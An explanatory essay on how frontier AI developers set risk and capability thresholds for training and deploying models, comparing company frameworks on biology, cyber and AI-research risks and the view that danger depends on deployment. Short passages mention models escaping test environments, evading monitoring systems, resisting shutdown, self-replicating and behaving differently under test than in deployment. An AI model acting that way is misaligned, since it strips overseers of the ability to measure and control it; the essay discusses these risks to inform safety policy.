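# Where the danger in a frontier AI model lies, and when a model is too dangerous to deploy

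## The decision and the ways of drawing the line

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to train further, use inside the company or release. The severe dangers they must consider include biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. No test of the model alone can settle this, because the danger also depends on who can use it and how. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen may do no harm while only a few trusted scientists can use it, and a weaker model may do a lot if anyone can download it and remove its protections. The decision therefore depends on where one thinks the danger lies, and developers, governments and researchers disagree about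 that.

The decision comes up at three points. During training, the developer decides whether to keep making the model more capable. It also decides whether to deploy the model internally, using it for real work such as writing the company's code, and whether to deploy it externally, making it available to outsiders through a product, a programming interface or published weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then download, run and modify). The risk starts before external deployment, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist and a model used inside a company can damage that company's systems. In external deployment, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch how people use it, close accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse,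 Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that publication can't be reversed, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

OpenAI made an early and much-discussed decision of this kind in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. The first company frameworks date from late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include most of the large American developers. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and four more joined them later. By December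 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies. Staged release is still in use. The Chinese developer Z.AI gave its model GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a programming interface, and published the weights last, according to an account that Tse and colleagues wrote partly from inside Z.AI.

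### From threat model to decision

The published frameworks vary in detail, but most of them share a chain of steps.

Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to deploy begins with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI model would add to each. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to the help an attacker would need. Or they can start from what the model does well and ask how someone might abuse those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. The result should be a scenario specific enough to test, with a type of attacker, a list of tasks and the abilities those tasks require.

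The developer uses the scenario to set a threshold, a line fixed in advance at which it must add protection or stop, and then evaluates the model against it. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most that a model can do, because a half-hearted test will place a dangerous model below the threshold. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, but only seven stated an intention to elicit full capabilities. Magic's and xAI's policies set thresholds without stating that intention.

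If the model crosses the first threshold, the developer adds safeguards: refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on access, and security around the weights. The developer then compares the remaining risk, called the residual risk, with a second threshold to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned use. People often confuse the two thresholds. A model that crosses the first can still be deployed if its developer can show that the residual risk falls below the second.

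Nine of the company policies in METR's survey set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" level, and as early as development for models at its "Critical" level.

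The second threshold is the least settled part of the chain. In the earlier March edition of its survey, METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Developers also disagree on what to measure the risk against. Some compare a model with the tools that existed at a fixed date, others with whatever is available now, including rival models. A fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows without any of them crossing a threshold.

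### Four kinds of threshold

Developers and regulators have tried defining thresholds in four different units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three of them, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds the fourth.

**Compute thresholds** are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Some laws use them because a developer knows this figure early, even before training starts. More computation has generally meant more capable models, so the figure gives some indication of danger. But the indication is indirect, because computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms can give a dangerous ability to a small model that falls below the threshold, while large harmless models exceed it. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first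 filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

**Capability thresholds** are defined by something the model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. They are the most common kind in company frameworks. Testers can measure an ability more easily than a risk, and abilities are much more closely linked to harm than compute is. But these thresholds leave out everything outside the model, including how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies were asking whether an ability *could* lead to disaster, but mostly not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because an ability that no attacker can access does little damage. A company that sets separate thresholds for hacking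 and biology without estimating the risk at either may also unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other.

**Risk thresholds** limit the harm itself, as a combination of likelihood and severity. Older industries set limits this way. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators draw two lines for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above one in ten thousand is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such lines, many industries also require the operator to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

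In principle, risk is the right unit for drawing the line. It puts every type of danger on one scale, and a company that has committed to a number beforehand will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But the risk is hard to estimate, because frontier AI has no record of failures comparable to the long ones aviation regulators work from. A company under pressure to release also has a reason to produce a low figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose choosing a risk limit, mapping the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and setting the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions then rest mainly on capability tests, while the risk limit justifies the threshold. That seems sensible, but the threshold still depends on the same shaky estimate, now made at an earlier stage where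 fewer people will look at it.

**Outcome-based thresholds**, which Meta adopted in February 2025, start from a short list of intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that would lead to them. The developer tests whether the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios. This works well for biology, where the same knowledge can serve a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist cell, because the developer tests for specific scenarios rather than general skill. However, Meta judges uniqueness partly by comparison with other companies' frontier models, so a rival's careless release can make it easier for every later model to pass.

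### Environment, source and capability

A threshold says how much is too much. It doesn't say where to look. For that, the most explicit scheme comes from China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the first version of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. It splits a risk into three parts. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a companion to version 2.0 for open-weight models (those with published weights), define them as follows:

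- The *deployment environment* is the setting in which the model operates: the field of use, the users, the regulations, the infrastructure that depends on it and the oversight available.
- The *threat source* is whatever could set off the harm. It may be a malicious user, but also human error, a faulty connection between systems, or a fault in the model.
- The *enabling capability* is the ability that makes the harm possible when the model has no extra safeguards. Assessors look hardest for "bottleneck" abilities, the ones whose absence would stop the plan.

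The analysis yields two kinds of line, which divide models into zones. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning on the way to it. Under Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a model that has not reached the yellow line can be used routinely with monitoring. Once a model crosses the yellow line, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and if it also crosses the red line, the developer must suspend development or deployment until the risk comes down. The laboratory applied these lines to 18 models in July 2025 and found none over a red line, but those models are now well behind the frontier, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. Its treatment of collusion between AI agents has held up better. The laboratory did not place models in any of these zones for that risk,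 because the relation between capability and risk is not enough to determine the zone.

The same ability can therefore fall on different sides of the line. If a company serves a model through a monitored interface and then publishes the weights, the model's abilities stay the same. But the environment is now anything that anyone builds, and the threat sources include skilled teams who can strip out the safeguards and pass the altered copy to people who could not have done it themselves. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as over the threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also add a fourth quantity, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. For instance, if every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders, the same biological skill in a model would matter less.

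The scheme gives no formula for combining the parts. Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgement, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The parts also do not get equal care in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that deployment context has received less systematic attention as a source of risk.

### The model's own behaviour

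The Chinese scheme classifies misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, under threat source. On its website, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists malicious outsiders as the threat source for misuse and the model itself as the threat source for loss of control. This puts two very different problems in one category. Identity checks and request filters protect against malicious people, but not against a model that takes a harmful step while an honest user is asking for something ordinary.

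A fourth place to look is propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Some rule-makers have begun to allow for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to define risk tiers by capability and lets them add propensities. Google DeepMind's framework, according to METR, has thresholds for misalignment as well as for misuse. Tendencies are awkward to test, however. To find out whether a model can write a working exploit, a tester can ask it for one and run the result. Testing whether it would attack something unasked depends on the model behaving the same way under test as in deployment, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models increasingly tell the two apart.

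### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how the factors interact. Every number here is invented, and chosen to keep the sums easy.

Suppose that a hundred people a year attempt a terrible attack. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.5% chance with it. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 a year to 0.5, so the model adds 0.4 a year, or one extra successful attack every two and a half years. This increase is the model's total uplift across all attackers. The developer can then repeat the calculation for different deployment arrangements.

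| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Sum | Extra attacks expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone, no safeguards | 100 × 0.4% | 0.4 |
| Open to everyone, safeguards stop 90% of the help | 0.4 × 10% | 0.04 |
| Vetted users only, 1% of attackers get through, no other safeguards | 0.4 × 1% | 0.004 |
| Added by theft: 5% yearly chance that stolen weights reach every attacker | 0.4 × 5% | 0.02 |

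Vetting leaves a risk of 0.004 extra attacks a year, or one in 250 years, before counting theft of the model's weights. Stolen weights bypass the vetting and add five times as much risk, which brings the total to about 0.024. Halving the chance of theft would cut that total by about 0.01, whereas making the vetting ten times stricter would cut it by less than 0.004. A developer with a risk threshold of 0.01 extra attacks a year would approve the vetted release only if it ignored theft.

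A compute threshold uses none of these numbers, and a capability threshold uses only the rise in the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, so it gives the same result whether there are a hundred attackers or two. The added risk also depends on what attackers could do without the model. If they could already reach 0.4% with a rival's open-weight model, this one adds 0.1 extra attacks rather than 0.4. The example also treats all successful attacks alike, though one that kills a million people is a much greater risk than one that kills ten.

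People who locate the danger in capability regard the jump from 0.1% to 0.5% as decisive, because every row of the table would be zero without it, and once the model has that capability, a single theft could lead to the harm. Those who look to deployment care most about the 90% and the 5%, which depend on how the developer serves, monitors and guards the model. Those who look to users care most about how many of the hundred get in. The example overstates the benefit of checking users a little, because the attackers who get past a check are unlikely to be the least competent ones.

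The fourth view includes a risk missing from the table, that the model does something catastrophic of its own accord. If the model carries out ten million tasks a year for honest people, with a one-in-a-billion chance of such an act on each, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 a year, two and a half times what remains after vetting. Some of this risk arises during internal deployment, before there are any customers to vet.

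## The view that danger lies in what a model can do

To cause harm, a model must be able to do something dangerous, no matter who misuses it or how its developer releases it. A model that can't help anyone make a pathogen adds nothing to the risk of a man-made pandemic, even if every terrorist has a copy. Most published frameworks start from this requirement.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the purest version of the rule. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. If a model reaches none of these levels, and none of the lower "tracked" levels that Google added in 2026, Google treats the risk as acceptable for further development and for release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the same logic to a misaligned model,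 one with bad aims of its own. Under that framework, one way to argue that such a model is safe is to show that it can't carry out tasks by itself.

A developer can also test a model's abilities before anyone outside the company uses it, when the developer can only guess who will sign up and what they will try. OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It tests a variant that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools, and it says testers should consider training the model further if the weights will be public. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

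The best argument for this view is that a model can be stolen. Filters and account checks run outside the model, and further training can undo the refusals it learned. Google warns that releasing or tampering with the weights may let people remove any safeguard. A thief who did this would have the model's full abilities without its protections, which is why Google defines its levels for a model with no safeguards.

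A focus on ability also lets companies make commitments in advance. Anthropic describes the principle behind its original policy as "if-then" commitments, which require the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a stated level of ability. A company can set that level before it has a finished product and customers waiting for it. Google also sets an alert threshold, which should warn it when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

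These companies hold that there is little reason to restrict a model without a dangerous ability, but that if a model has one, the developer has to show why going ahead is safe. None of them thinks ability alone settles the matter, since a model that reaches a capability level can still be cleared if its safeguards are good enough.

### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI's current thresholds come from version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google's thresholds come from version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, and Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, use the label CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2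 for help with novel ones.

| Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human help | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
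| Google, tracked level | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | Review of the residual risk before external deployment |
| Google, critical level | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same review with a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough), and stronger security |
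| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Anthropic keeps up filters, vetting of users exempted from them, testing for ways round them, and security |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop and use a novel weapon | At least the same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on the most worrying routes |

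The companies roughly agree on the lower threshold: all of them worry about a model helping someone with modest training or resources do what once took much more. They differ on the upper one. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that helps an expert do something new, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, but lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could complete the work. For CB-2, the weapon must also be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

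The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline leaves less for the new model to add, so two companies could test the same model and find different amounts of uplift.

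### Cyberattacks

| Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
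| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Google, critical level | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safety case before external deployment, and stronger security |
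| Anthropic | No threshold | No automatic consequence |

At the High level, OpenAI requires protection against the model itself because hacking skill threatens the other safeguards. A model that could work alone for long periods and escape its test environment or evade the systems that monitor it could leave OpenAI unable to track any of the other risks. A capability threshold can therefore address part of the danger from a model's behaviour without anyone having to predict that behaviour.

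Google is less concerned about the theft of a model that is good at hacking. It reasons that society can respond to a theft by automating its defences and adapting, and that the strongest security is therefore probably not worth the harm to innovation. This assumes that defenders have enough time, and Google doesn't estimate how much they would need.

The gap in Anthropic's table matters more. Under the policy, no level of hacking skill triggers anything by itself, although a skilled model might cross one of the other thresholds. According to Anthropic (2026), the company can still pause development whenever it sees fit, and any company can restrict a model without a rule requiring it to. But outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a threshold it hasn't set. OpenAI did set one, and according to its *Path to Astra*, Astra became its first model to cross the Critical threshold for cyber in September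 2026.

### AI research

The third ability, doing AI research well, is less obviously dangerous because it hurts nobody directly. The companies fear that if models make AI development much faster, every other dangerous ability will arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone has the safeguards ready.

| Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
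| OpenAI, Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Google, acceleration level | Has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Safety case before external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, and security at level 3 |
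| Google, automation level | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same, with security at level 4 |
| Anthropic | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or has plausibly caused much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic checks of model behaviour, and reports with outside review |

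(Google's security levels follow a scale by RAND, a research institute, on which a higher number means protection against stronger attackers.)

Anthropic's threshold counts progress as doubled when one year brings two years' worth. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of nine times. Doubled progress would then mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, in one year, rather than 18. This is different from researchers becoming twice as productive, since doubling the work put into research doesn't necessarily double the progress.

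OpenAI's Critical level requires much more speed. Its example is the step from its model o1 to its successor o3 in four weeks, which implies that the same step would take about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If AI tripled the rate of progress and the trend pointed to further acceleration, Anthropic's threshold would probably be crossed, but OpenAI's speed test would not be met. OpenAI could still apply its other test, the superhuman researcher, but that requires judging a model rather than counting weeks.

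These thresholds make it harder to believe that a developer can measure a model's danger just by testing it. Google proposes to rely partly on its own records of how much AI speeds up its work, because it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder to get such a speedup. That seems reasonable, but the records can show a speedup only after it has begun. Anthropic deals with this by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

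Under that wording, a company can meet a capability threshold without having any model that meets it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a November 2026 filing with the American securities regulator in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

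### Before release or during training

If theft is the main worry, a threshold that takes effect only at release comes too late. The companies handle this differently.

Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. If a model crosses the biology or cyber threshold, Google can keep using and training it internally as long as it considers the weights secure enough. It regards background checks and access restrictions as adequate protection against misuse by its own staff. For AI research, Google also reviews high-risk internal deployments. This approach is coherent as long as the security works, because a filter on a public product doesn't prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

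OpenAI's Critical level can stop training, but only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it has considerable control over how long a halt lasts. A Critical rating also does not rule out release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that a small group of vetted customers had received a model with that rating. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release.

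Anthropic once committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026 it has kept one list of measures it plans to take whatever other companies do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, while for itself it promises protections at least as strong as the existing ones. Under this policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose criticism thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risk.

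### The dangers that OpenAI does not track

Before OpenAI sets a threshold, it has to decide which abilities deserve one. OpenAI gives an ability a formal threshold only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
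- **Net new.** Nobody could already cause the harm on that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using tools of the kind available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following.

The criteria keep the list short, which is useful because a company that tracked every conceivable harm would spread its testers thin and set off so many alarms that staff would learn to ignore them. The definition of severe harm also leaves out most of the fraud, abuse and bad advice that OpenAI handles through ordinary usage rules.

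The requirement that a danger be measurable is harder to defend, because it can exclude a danger for reasons unrelated to its severity. OpenAI sets no formal threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information (it also cites physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material). Nor does it set one for a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, because it considers the threat model too immature.

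OpenAI puts such abilities in a second group, called Research Categories, and studies them further. Some of them still trigger requirements. For example, if a model that has reached High or Critical in a tracked field also shows an ability to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards can withstand it. Having a separate group is a fair answer to part of the complaint, since a threshold can't be enforced if nobody can test for it, but it means the weakest rules apply to the dangers that testers understand least.

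Persuasion was the most disputed exclusion. The first version of the framework set a separate threshold for it, rating a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief they would normally resist. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. It still prohibits using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence campaigns.

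OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion fails. The last criterion is the most likely, because opinions usually shift slowly and other people can argue back. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but said this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the ability.

Google's treatment of manipulation supports him. Google also believes that manipulation does harm more slowly than other misuse and that social defences can work against it, but it concludes only that the weights of a persuasive model don't justify very expensive security. It still keeps a critical level, marked as exploratory, for a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. That seems the better policy, because a slow harm gives people time to respond only if someone is watching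 for it.

### Acting without proof

A developer can add safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or add them unless tests show that it has not. The difference matters most for models near the threshold, where the evidence is mixed.

Anthropic moved to the second approach in October 2024, when its policy stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model on its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed the next set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included tighter security around the weights and filters to block dangerous biological requests.

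The rule took effect that month with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. But the model had more knowledge of the subject than its predecessors, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger as it had for them. It activated ASL-3 for that model only, as a precaution, and left open the possibility of withdrawing the measures if further study showed they were unnecessary.

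OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer to carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the test for High. Anthropic's rule had put the burden of proof on whoever wanted weaker protection, while OpenAI used the discretion its framework gives it to decide by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

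The case for precaution depends on whether the expected harm it prevents outweighs the burden it imposes. Let *p* be the probability that a model has become dangerously capable, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *B* the burden of the safeguards. Adding them makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. If *L* is a share of the harm from a pandemic and *B* is some computing power and a number of wrongly refused biology students, even a small *p* justifies the safeguards. Halting development is far more burdensome than running a filter, so the developer needs a higher *p* before a halt makes sense. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra in August 2026, when the company knew only that the model might have reached the Critical level.

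Precaution has a drawback that grows as models improve. Blockchain News, summarising Anthropic's review of its policy, reports that models now pass most of the quick biology tests, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low. Yet passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high, and by the time a laboratory trial with real people has finished, more powerful models are already on sale. This uncertainty may never be resolved. If a developer can't rule out danger for any new model, every new model crosses the threshold, so the threshold no longer separates one model from another and the decision to deploy rests entirely on the safeguards.

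Anthropic met the same difficulty with its threshold for AI research in early 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, but it meant that the decision about the threshold now made little difference to what Anthropic did.

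### Who decides what is significant

Critics of capability thresholds can point to their vague wording. OpenAI asks whether help is "meaningful", Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly" help, and Google looks for "substantially" faster progress. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these after seeing the same test results, and Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The decision is also made within the company that wants to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually decide.

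The company also controls the wording of its policy, and has changed it several times. Anthropic's first policy treated an early ability to survive and replicate independently as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the level first described, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for more testing instead. On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. It revised its threshold for AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

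Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, some of them good. It argued, for example, that a jailbreak that unlocks the model for huge numbers of users is more likely to help a novice get a weapon than theft by one of a few employees. The revision of CB-2 is harder to defend. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older threshold covered models that help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model that can replace a world-leading specialist from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to reach, because a model could give such a team a great deal of help without replacing the specialist.

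Defenders reply that precise tests would be worse. A fixed test score goes out of date within months. Anthropic gave up tests specified in advance because they could miss new risks, or trigger well below the level of real concern. The vague terms also have partial definitions. "Basic technical backgrounds" means something like an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's "meaningful" help means help beyond what someone could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Any other way of deciding needs judgement too. For example, applying a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe requires someone to estimate that probability.

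The history of the AI research threshold supports this reply. It is the most numerical of Anthropic's thresholds, with its doubling and its factor of five, and it has needed the most clarification. In April 2026 the company explained that it meant doubled progress, not doubled productivity. In July it decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI sped up research dramatically but other causes slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. The numbers did not remove the need to judge how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

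OpenAI has since suggested a more general measure. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, describes a proposal under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold of ability. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which it considers the nearest thing to an IQ for models. This would give everyone a common scale, but OpenAI accepts that such scores don't guarantee control. A single figure for general ability also can't show whether a model is good at virology or poetry.

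The vagueness is probably unavoidable, and the defenders are right that it doesn't make the thresholds meaningless. If a developer has to explain in public why a model's help to novices isn't "meaningful", anyone who runs a better test can show that the explanation is wrong. The defenders' reply is much weaker on who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI may ask outside experts for an opinion, but it decides when. Anthropic requires a full external review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, although the trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one at other times. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release. Anthropic itself believes it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those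 arguments are good enough.

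## The view that danger lies in how a model is deployed

Capability thresholds rest on the assumption that some abilities are dangerous wherever people use them. The best-known argument against it is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing the setting it will be used in, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the model doesn't have access to.

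Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment. Her manager might send the same words in good faith. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model can't distinguish the two emails. The only way to ensure that it never writes a phishing email is to stop it from writing emails.

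Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology. Someone planning an attack would have to obtain materials, keep cell cultures alive and spread the result, and most questions that come up along the way are ordinary biotechnology questions. A model that refused all of them would be useless to biologists. Making a model truthful doesn't prevent misuse either, because someone who wants to mislead the public can have it summarise real news stories accurately and then add the misleading context themselves.

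This complaint differs from the usual one about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer questions it has learned to refuse. A developer might be able to fix a jailbreak, but has nothing to fix when an attacker asks for a persuasive email, because that request doesn't bypass any safeguard.

The argument works better for emails than for pathogens. A request to make a named virus spread more easily contains much of the context needed to judge it, and a model can refuse it without turning away many legitimate users. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, and some biological instructions come close to that. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or deployment around it, and that it is unhelpful to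 rule out either with a blanket statement.

Developers can also recover some of the missing context by looking at whole accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an investigator who reviews hundreds of requests from one customer has far more evidence than a model judging a single request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 10,000 belongs to a phisher, and that a phisher is 1.1 times as likely as an honest marketer to send each request the investigator sees. After one request, the odds that the customer is a phisher are still only about 1 to 9,000. A hundred such requests multiply the original odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, which makes it more likely than not that the customer is a phisher. Requests from the same account aren't independent, so in practice the evidence would build up more slowly, and the developer can collect it only if it can see the account.

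In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to whole attacks. An attacker might use a model to search social media profiles, choose targets and write the messages, but only the attacker's own program connects these steps. Giving the model more information about its user would make the user's intentions easier to judge. But it would also break the basic computer security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs, and would create a new store of personal data to steal.

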